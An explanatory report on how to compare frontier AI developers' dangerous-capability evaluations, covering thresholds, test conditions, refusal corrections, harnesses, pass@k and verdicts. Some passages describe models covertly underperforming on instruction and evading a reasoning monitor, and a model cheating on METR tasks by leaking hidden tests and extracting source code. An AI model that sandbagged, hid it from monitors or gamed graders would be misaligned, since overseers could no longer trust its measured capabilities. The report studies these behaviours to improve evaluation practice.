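Developers have some good reasons to use different tests, but a reason to run a special test seldom justifies skipping a common one. For each reason below, we therefore also consider whether it prevents the developer from running both.

Nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm. Google DeepMind used laboratory trials partly because of what it called "the disconnect between model evaluations and real-world risk". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of reports from three developers, calls AI evaluation a "still-emerging science". The EU's Code of Practice accepts many methods, including question sets,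 uplift studies and simulations.

OpenAI's experience shows that tests can easily go wrong. It retired two biology tests with the Astra card. In one, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that only one would, but some versions inferred it from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. Even so, the final Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other test, models designed DNA sequences and a separate AI model estimated how well they would bind. OpenAI worried that it would become hard to tell whether a model was skilled or was imitating the scoring model's mistakes. The replacement tests also have uncertainties, and OpenAI set provisional danger thresholds for the three new ones after consulting 14 outside experts.

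This uncertainty justifies some variety in tests. If every company had relied on the protein-binding test, they all would have had the same leak. But the uncertainty is also a reason to keep at least one common test, because two companies with different experimental tests can't tell whether their models differ or only their methods do.

Developers also have different threat models. OpenAI thinks a main obstacle for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge scientists gain through experience, so all four of its tests for the High threshold concern that knowledge or troubleshooting. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its levels on the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need for them. Google's red-team exercises therefore go through an attack stage by stage and compare the model's help with what people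 can find on the web. In cybersecurity, Meta counts large-scale fraud among its threats and tests social engineering, or tricking people. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems, so its experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system.

A different threat model is the best justification for using different tests, provided the developer explains how each test relates to its threat model. OpenAI does this for most of its biology tests. Readers can then dispute the threat model itself, for example by arguing that planning or obtaining materials is a bigger obstacle than laboratory skill. Without such an explanation, a developer could cite a different threat model to justify any choice of test.

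Developers keep some test material secret to prevent misuse. OpenAI withholds the detailed attack scenarios behind its biology safeguards. It also hasn't named the products in which Astra found previously unknown flaws, because attackers could exploit those flaws before the makers fix them.

Secrecy also prevents contamination, in which test questions or answers end up in a model's training data and the model recalls them. Contamination may partly explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a V8 flaw from 2023 and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to turn that flaw into a working attack, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to run its own code.

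OpenAI responded by building a private version of ExploitBench from the June to August 2026 browser flaws mentioned earlier, which became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. This gives a better estimate of Astra's skill but makes outside comparison harder. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could include some of the earliest flaws in OpenAI's set, and the test may not be as fresh for it as for Astra. According to Business Standard, a November 2026 Anthropic paper recommended using new and varied test data to reduce contamination. If each company followed that advice separately, they would share even fewer tests.

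The need for secrecy justifies withholding test questions from the public, but not hiding how they were designed or refusing to let trusted testers use them. OpenAI has described TroubleshootingBench without releasing its questions. The test asks three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols that are not available online, and has a baseline from 12 experts with PhDs. OpenAI has also shown its attack scenarios to selected outsiders. Several companies have used the VCT, even though the institute describes the questions OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 as held out.

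Tests also become too easy as models improve. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by experts with internet access. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this in January 2025 as part of a general acceleration. Opus 4.7 later scored 96% on Anthropic's Cybench subset, and Anthropic concluded that the latest models had saturated nearly all tests of that type. OpenAI retired its in-house capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench for the same reason, and it may retire two of its four tests for the High biology threshold.

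A developer is right to replace a test that its models nearly always pass. But companies do so at different times and choose different replacements, which is how Anthropic and xAI lost Cybench as a common test. Reporting the old test one last time beside the new one reduces the problem, as OpenAI did with its two retired biology tests. Old tests also remain useful for weaker models. A test that can't separate the best models from each other can still show a large difference between a model that scores 96% and one that scores 50% under the same conditions.

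### Practical and commercial reasons

Developers mostly want to know how a new model differs from their last one. OpenAI reports most of Astra's capability results alongside those of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Sandbox Bench, an in-house set of 22 software targets, Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. OpenAI can infer from this that its newer model may need stronger safeguards, but an outsider can't learn anything about Anthropic's models from it. Anthropic likewise reused the cyber tests from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, when it tested Opus 4.7, so that it could compare the two.

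Keeping a company's results comparable with its own earlier ones can make them harder to compare with other companies' results. When OpenAI updated its scoring of ExploitBench to match the public leaderboard more closely, Astra's scores became easier to compare with those of other companies' models but harder to compare with the figures in the Sol card. Continuity is a good reason to keep old in-house tests, but not to leave out common ones, because a developer can run both.

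Some system cards show several companies' models on one chart, though the results may come from different testers. Anthropic says its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' published results or public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. Readers can't assume these figures are comparable until the source shows that the tests matched.

Cost affects the choice most when a test needs people. Transformer noted that red-teaming is slower and more expensive than running benchmarks. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for 29 hours before it broke out of a browser's protections. They then discovered that the browser build lacked some of the public version's security measures, so they supervised Astra for another 12 hours until it succeeded against the official release. Few companies could provide that much expert supervision for every model.

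Anthropic gave its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that it skipped the tests with human experts and participants because the model was not at the frontier, and that it ruled out the CB-2 threshold because its stronger models had not reached it. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it assumes that the models rank in the same order on every relevant skill, which isn't quite true. On one part of an RNA test, Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. Cost can justify testing a clearly weaker model less, but it is a poor reason to leave out an automated question set that a much smaller organisation could run.

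Release deadlines can prevent some tests from being completed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several developers, studied how easily others could monitor Astra's reasoning. It completed four tests but could not complete those in which the model acts as an agent, and OpenAI attributes the limited depth of the analysis to the short testing time. These tests concerned monitoring, so they are only indirect evidence about biology and cybersecurity evaluations. A deadline doesn't justify a missing result, because the developer sets the release date and can move it.

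A developer that releases a model before the evidence is complete can at least assume the worse outcome. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology while acknowledging that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The rating is therefore partly a precaution, which matters when comparing Astra with another model.

Commercial interest is the hardest cause to prove. Low scores on danger tests make a release easier to defend, and Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that AI companies implicitly rely on such scores to justify claims of safety. According to Business Standard, much of the testing still happens inside the companies that sell the models, so the people choosing the tests may work for a company that benefits from a particular result. That gives them a motive to choose easier tests, but it isn't evidence that they did. OpenAI's new cyber tests contributed to a Critical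 verdict that required costly safeguards, so it's hard to explain those tests as an attempt to make Astra look harmless.

Commercial advantage never justifies choosing a different danger test. To judge whether it played a part, a reader can check when a developer dropped a test, whether it published the final score, and whether it chose the replacement before seeing the new model's results. OpenAI says it was working to replace its two retired biology tests before it began testing Astra. If so, Astra's results can't have prompted the change.

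## Checking the conditions behind each score

After comparing thresholds and tests, a reader should check whether the developers ran a shared test under the same conditions. Scores depend on those conditions as well as on the model, and changing the conditions can affect a score more than moving to a new generation of models does.

The table lists eight conditions to compare, how each usually changes a score, and where developers tend to describe it in a system card.

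| Condition | Usual effect on the score | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Later versions, and versions that use more computing, usually score higher | Opening pages, chart labels, notes under tables |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters lower it; counting refusals as successes raises it | Introduction to the capability tests, then each test's description |
| Harness and tools | Better memory, more tools and access to source code raise it | Each test's description |
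| Reasoning effort and token budget | More of either usually raises it | Chart axes and labels |
| Number of attempts | Counting the best of several attempts raises it | The name of the metric, such as pass@4 |
| Answer format | Picking one answer from a list is easier than picking several or writing one | Each test's description |
| Task subset | Depends on which tasks the developer left out | The number of tasks, compared with the original benchmark |
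| Cheating | Counting it as success raises the score; counting it as failure lowers it | The description of the grading |

Cards often don't give enough detail to match the conditions, so it helps to know which way a difference in conditions shifts the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the three 2025 reports it compared gave full details of elicitation. Suppose model A scores higher than model B. If B had the easier conditions, equal conditions would only widen A's lead. If A had the easier conditions, they may explain the lead, and we can't tell from the scores which model is more capable.

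### Model version

One product name can cover versions that perform differently. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses more parallel computing. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter.

The extra computing doesn't help equally on every test. In the later GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that Pro scored 16.5% on designing DNA sequences and GPT-5.5 scored 13.82%. On the protein-binding test, Pro scored 0.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. All four results were far below OpenAI's respective danger thresholds of 90% and 30%, so either version would have led to the same conclusion. The choice of version would matter much more for a model close to a threshold.

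Models also change over time. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch. Outside testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training ends. Further training can make the model more skilled or more likely to refuse. A reader should note the exact version beside each score. When two figures exist for an older model, the one in the newer model's table is usually better for comparing the two models.

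### Safeguards and refused questions

Testers correct for refused questions in different ways. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions and a danger threshold of 80%. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as successes. That is 38 right answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the total. Leaving out those 16 answers would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86.4%.

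The raw score counts every question Astra refused as wrong, and OpenAI's adjusted score counts them all as right. SecureBio's method assumes that Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, which is doubtful if a model mostly refuses the more specialised questions. OpenAI's adjustment is a sensible precaution because it gives an upper bound, but it is a poor basis for ranking models, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

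The same correction added 15 points to Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench, 7 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and 4 on ProtocolQA, where Astra stayed below the danger mark. Astra also refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in its reported scores to this safety training rather than new ability.

Some charts mix corrected and uncorrected scores. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4's uncorrected tacit-knowledge score beside newer models' corrected scores. GPT-5.4 scored 65% before the correction and 83.8% after it, while the best of the new models, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 84.1% after it. A reader who missed OpenAI's note under the chart would think GPT-5.4 was about 19 points behind Terra, but the gap was 0.3 points with both scores corrected.

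A helpful-only model avoids most of this guesswork, and OpenAI used one for its newest biology tests. The helpful-only version of Astra scored lower than the standard version on predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 to 0.40), but slightly higher on predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 to 0.42). Removing refusals takes extra training or a different training run, which can change other abilities too. OpenAI put the better of the two human-protein results in its table. That is sensible for an upper bound, but it gives OpenAI's model an advantage over a competitor's model that may have been tested in only one version.

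Models can also underperform without refusing. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions, and the experiment gives no evidence that it held back in its real capability tests. But the result makes low scores from the newest models harder to rely on, whatever conditions the developer reports.

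### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Developers could remove much of the confusion by publishing two results for each danger, one from the model without safeguards and one with them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for this practice. Readers who see only the result without safeguards can't tell how dangerous the released product is. If a developer publishes only the result with safeguards, poor safeguards can look effective because the model is weak, and nobody may notice until the developer uses them on a more capable model.

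Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now well out of date. They measured the models' chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
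| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Both columns are needed to identify GPT-4o as both knowledgeable and willing. It looks no more worrying than o1 if only knowledge is considered. If only compliance is considered, o1 looks like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its refusals. The study was a demonstration, not a safety assessment. Without access to models that lacked safeguards, it used the mild questions as a substitute, and it describes its cut-offs (60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance) as arbitrary.

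A developer might object that attackers could use detailed scores to decide which models are worth targeting. Bowen and colleagues propose a minimum that would reveal less. Each company would state whether its model exceeds a preset danger threshold, and government testers would get access to the model without its safeguards.

Even a company that publishes both kinds of result has to explain what "with safeguards" means. For the Astra card, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the product's filters. The results therefore measure only the model's own refusals, and the product should be harder to jailbreak. A reader comparing two companies needs results from the same form of each model.

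The effort setting can also differ between the two results. OpenAI runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and general safety tests at the lowest setting it deploys. The capability scores and refusal rates therefore come from different configurations of the model, and users may never encounter that combination. Readers would need refusal rates at maximum effort to compare both results for the same configuration.

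### Harness, tools and reasoning effort

The clearest recent evidence on harnesses comes from outside dangerous-capability testing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports one model's results in two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so it could continue from earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

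| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points, but Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Effort made little difference in the Provider Adapter, where every score was close to the ceiling.

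OpenAI had already explained the main cause in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

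OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness is better for comparing models. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, because they best match real use. ARC Prize prefers a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and now publishes labeled results from both setups. OpenAI has the stronger argument for judging danger, because an attacker will use whatever works best, so a score from a harness that erases the model's memory could greatly understate the danger. ARC Prize's approach is safer for ranking models, unless every model gets an equally good harness of its own. If one model had a tailored harness and another a generic one, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect how well the harnesses were engineered.

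When Astra came out, news coverage often wrongly compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this too. Astra's score with the Standard harness is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's.

The same differences affect danger tests. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, without giving GPT-5.6 the source code or a description of the flaw, either of which would have made the task easier. Another developer could supply both and report a higher score for a weaker model. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes runs with extended thinking off and effort at its default setting, though the model had a "think" tool for reasoning between steps. For its expert-supervised attacks, OpenAI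 gave Astra web access, its highest effort setting and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. The two sets of tests had different purposes, but they show how much effort one company can add while another uses its defaults.

Test conditions can differ slightly even between one company's own cards. For the test of predicting how well viral shells package DNA, the GPT-5.6 card describes a computer with a graphics processor and 1,000 sequences to predict, while the Astra card describes one with an ordinary processor and 1,100 sequences. OpenAI still compares Astra's score of 0.528 with Sol's 0.529, a gap that would mean little even under identical conditions.

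Effort labels are also a poor guide to how much computing a model used. In the Standard harness, Astra's run cost $26,098 at maximum effort and $49,791 with no reasoning. Companies define their own labels, so "high" may mean different things at different companies. Tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or money would be better units. OpenAI plots Astra's ExploitGym results against the number of output tokens, up to a fixed maximum. If Anthropic published a similar curve, readers could compare two models at the same token budget. A single score doesn't show whether the model had stopped improving or had run out of tokens.

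### Number of attempts

A model that rarely succeeds can still get a high score if the tester counts the best of many attempts. Developers usually report this as pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. They often run the model more than k times and estimate the figure. If a model succeeds in c out of n runs on a task, the estimate for that task is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

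C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random include no success. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 100%. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

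If a model succeeds in 2 of 16 runs, its pass@1 score is 2/16, or 12.5%. Of the 1,820 ways to choose 12 of those runs, 91 contain only failures, so its pass@12 score is 1 − 91/1,820, or 95%. Its pass@4 score is 45%. One company could therefore publish 95% using pass@12 while another published 12.5% using pass@1, for the same model on the same task.

The number of runs matters as well as k. At the usual 95% confidence level, two successes in 16 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 38%. The chance of at least one success in 12 new attempts could then be anywhere from 17% to 99%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this uncertainty, but readers can't judge how uncertain a result is if the card gives only k.

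Readers can't convert an average pass@1 score into a pass@12 score. Two models could both score 50% at pass@1, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by solving every task half the time. At pass@12, the first would still score 50% and the second would score almost 100%.

OpenAI's recent cards use several of these measures. OpenAI scored CVE-Bench by pass@1 over three runs, and the protein-binding test by pass@4. ExploitBench allows five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ends with the model running its own code, the model gets all 16 marks. Otherwise it gets a mark for each stage it reached in at least one attempt, so six marks from one attempt and four different ones from another give a total of ten. Astra's 100% on that test means it succeeded at least once on every flaw, though it may have failed some attempts.

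A reader who knows whether a condition raises or lowers scores can sometimes compare results obtained under different conditions. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, provides an example. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and Sol 68.7%. Suppose another company reported 80% for its own model at pass@1, with the other conditions matched. A reader could conclude that this model was stronger than Sol, which solved fewer tasks even with four attempts at each. The reader couldn't rank it against Astra, because the extra attempts might account for Astra's lead.

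The notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview give a score of 100% at pass@1 on Cybench, a stronger result than 100% at pass@12 would be. Anthropic may count attempts differently on other tests and for later models, so readers need more than a percentage. They also need k and the number of runs from the system card for the model in question.

Which k matters for safety depends on the attack. A hacker whose program fails can often try again, and can see at once when it works, so a high k may be realistic. OpenAI, however, chose pass@1 for CVE-Bench, partly because repeated attempts could alert the target's defenders. A novice with twelve different answers to a laboratory problem may need weeks of experiments to find the right one, so pass@12 on a biology quiz would probably exaggerate how much the model helps.

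### Answer format and task subset

How much a model can score by guessing depends on the question format. With four options and one right answer, guessing scores 25% on average. If the model must pick out which of four statements are correct, and any combination is possible, the chance of guessing right falls to one in 16. With ten statements, it falls to one in 1,024. Open-ended questions are even harder to guess, but they need a grader, whose strictness affects the score.

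VCT shows how format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a version with a single correct choice, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, which requires the model to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling that kept o3's greater skill from raising its score. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change in results. Both models date from 2025 and are far weaker than today's, so the case is useful only for showing the effect of format.

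Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology problems. The format also affects comparisons with people, because the virologists' average of 22.1% comes from the harder format. Comparing a model's single-choice score with that average makes the model look better than it should.

Testers also leave tasks out, often for practical reasons. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because it had trouble adapting the others to its systems, and Anthropic ran 35 of Cybench's 40 because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved all 34 challenges but would have failed the six missing ones, its score on the full set would be 85%. With 35 challenges, the equivalent minimum is 87.5%. This difference matters little when two models' scores are far apart, but it could easily reverse their ranking when the scores are close.

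It matters more when a developer chooses tasks by difficulty. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a hacking set of 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had seldom solved even with a lot of computing power. OpenAI needed tasks that its newer models hadn't already mastered, but this selection guarantees GPT-5.3-Codex a low score. Another company's model with the same overall skill but different weaknesses would probably score higher and wrongly look more capable.

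A subset can also change from one card to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on 350 VCT questions, and Astra scored 55.78% on 322, before the correction for refusals. If OpenAI simply removed 28 questions, Sol's score on the remaining ones could be anywhere from about 52% to 60%, so the two published figures are not enough to tell whether Astra improved. SEC-bench Pro, by contrast, grew when its maintainers added Linux tasks after May 2026. OpenAI tested Astra on the May version.

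### How testers score cheating

Models sometimes find a way to pass a test without doing the task. The tester then has to decide whether to count the attempt as a success, count it as a failure, or discard it. METR (2026) showed how much this decision can affect a score when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

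METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the secret tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

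| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical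 threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. Two testers with the same scoring rule could therefore get different results if only one clearly told the model what it was not allowed to do. Their results could also differ if one detected more of the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under any scoring rule.

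The line is harder to draw in cybersecurity, because finding an unintended way in is part of what an attacker does. ExploitGym counts a success only if the model retrieves a hidden flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. The ExploitBench run in which Astra recalled a different flaw would have failed under that rule. The rule suits a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but it may understate the danger from a model that gets in another way, since the victim would be no better off.

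Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitGym, and it could control the conditions for both models. To compare Mythos 5.1 with Astra, a reader would have to check that Anthropic also used the updated version of the benchmark, which keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during a run. The token limit and the rule about unintended flaws would have to match as well.

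## Checking how each developer gets from scores to a verdict

Two developers can run the same test under the same conditions, get the same score and still reach different verdicts, because each has its own rule for interpreting that score. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, OpenAI sets its warning mark at 31% and Anthropic at 22.1%, so a score of 25% would concern only Anthropic. Both marks are based on the scores of virologists who took the test. Anthropic uses their average, and OpenAI estimates what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score.

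The latest models score far above both marks, so the choice of mark no longer affects the outcome on this test, though it still does on others. Developers generally reach a verdict by applying a cut-off they fixed in advance, comparing the model with people or with earlier models, or asking experts to judge. Most combine these methods, so it helps readers to identify which one decided the outcome and what result would have changed it.

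### Cut-offs and human scores

A fixed cut-off is the easiest rule to check because outsiders can see whether a model crossed it, and a developer that published it beforehand can't quietly move it after a bad result. But choosing the number is difficult, and OpenAI admits that it struggled to set cut-offs for its three newest biology tests and expects to change them as it learns more. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60 on the human-protein test and 0.45 against 0.75 on the coronavirus test. OpenAI offers no evidence that a model scoring 0.75 on the coronavirus test could help create a dangerous virus, or that one scoring 0.45 couldn't. It also published the cut-offs and the scores in the same document, so outsiders can't confirm that it chose the cut-offs first.

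Human scores make a cut-off easier to interpret. OpenAI, for example, based its cut-offs for the High biology threshold on how well experts did on the same tests.

| Test | Source of the mark | Mark | Astra's raw score | Counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 80th percentile, estimated from 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
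| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeds two of the four marks on its raw scores, and three if refusals count as successes. OpenAI cites those three to explain why it treats the model as High, but it doesn't say how many would have been enough. A developer that required all four could have used the same table to justify a lower rating.

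A human baseline also depends on which people took the test and how long they had. OpenAI's 80% mark for tacit knowledge reflects the experts' combined knowledge, and a typical expert working alone might score lower. On a test of modelling and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compares its models with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The participants had at most two to three hours and would presumably have done better with a week.

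Even in a fair comparison with experts, a low score supports a stronger conclusion than a high one. If a model scores below experts after thorough elicitation, it probably can't replace them on that task. If it scores above them, it answers the questions better than they do, but the developer still has to explain how much that would help an attacker.

### Comparison with earlier models

Comparing a new model with the last one takes little work, and the developer can keep the test conditions the same. The method works well when the earlier model was already over the threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model because it is generally more capable than models the company already treated that way. That reasoning holds even if nobody can say exactly where the threshold is.

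The method is much weaker for clearing a model. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 after finding that it was only modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and had much the same weaknesses. But Anthropic had called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 less clear than earlier ones, and it later used the verdict on Mythos 5.1 to help place Opus 5.5. Any mistake about Mythos 5 could therefore carry over to the verdicts on both later models. Small improvements also compound, so five successive gains of 15% double a score. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new model with one fixed older model as well as with its predecessor.

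### Expert judgement

Experts can notice problems that no question set covers, but they may disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biology experts gave it a median of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. With so few raters, a different panel could have produced a noticeably different result.

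Anthropic gave these experts' observations more weight than its automated tests. On the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 scored above Anthropic's benchmark, the 75th percentile of the human participants. It also beat ESM-2, an existing protein model, at predicting which modified virus shells would package DNA. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below CB-2, because the people working with it saw it offer few original ideas, show poor strategic judgement, misreport research findings and give badly calibrated estimates.

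OpenAI set a stricter threshold than Anthropic did, on its own version of the virus-shell test. Astra scored below it, which counts as evidence that the model is not Critical. Astra would have exceeded the threshold if OpenAI had used ESM-2's score, as Anthropic did. The models' scores still can't be compared, because Anthropic bases its benchmark on a version with no labelled examples.

Anthropic also had evidence that pointed towards CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce specialists. In an exercise with Frontier Design Group, five teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant-disease specialist from those of teams with a general microbiologist, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. The specialists did slightly better overall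 and spotted a technical trade-off the model had missed, so Anthropic had reasons not to treat the exercise as decisive. But it gives no rule for weighing the exercise against the red-teaming, so readers can't tell how much better the generalists would have had to do to change the verdict.

OpenAI also combines tests with judgement. For its August warning about Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI cited expert assessments alongside test results.

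### What the 2025 reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti examined how well developers explain their results. They used the STREAM reporting checklist to grade how three system cards from spring 2025 reported each chemical or biological benchmark. The cards covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently before all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies to comment. They chose these cards partly for their detail, so reporting across the industry is probably worse than the results suggest.

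Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in part or in full by at least one card, and eight of those were met in full. Each card met far fewer on any single test. OpenAI's best result was 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Much of the missing information would have been easy to add. Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies to give confidence intervals for its VCT score, and the only one to omit human scores.

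No card met the other seven criteria. For instance, none gave an example test question or stated what evidence would have changed the verdict. The second omission matters most here, because a developer that hasn't stated what would change its verdict can explain away almost any score. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a formula. They suggest that developers at least publish in advance which results would indicate a higher risk than expected.

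Leaving out a comparison can change how readers judge a model's scores. In the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, and readers saw a moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The VCT comparison favors the model, because the virologists took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers would want to know why Google DeepMind considered a model with roughly expert-level scores to be below its threshold.

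The audit covered only three documents and left out red-teaming and uplift studies. The auditors had also helped write the checklist they used to grade the companies.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, criticised the same generation of reports more sharply, arguing in 2025 that they mostly failed to support the companies' claims. The companies reported high scores on dangerous-capability tests without explaining why those scores indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model still couldn't give novices meaningful help. OpenAI also cleared its models in cybersecurity because they didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, but it hadn't said what score would be too high, and one system, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that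 Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, but that didn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

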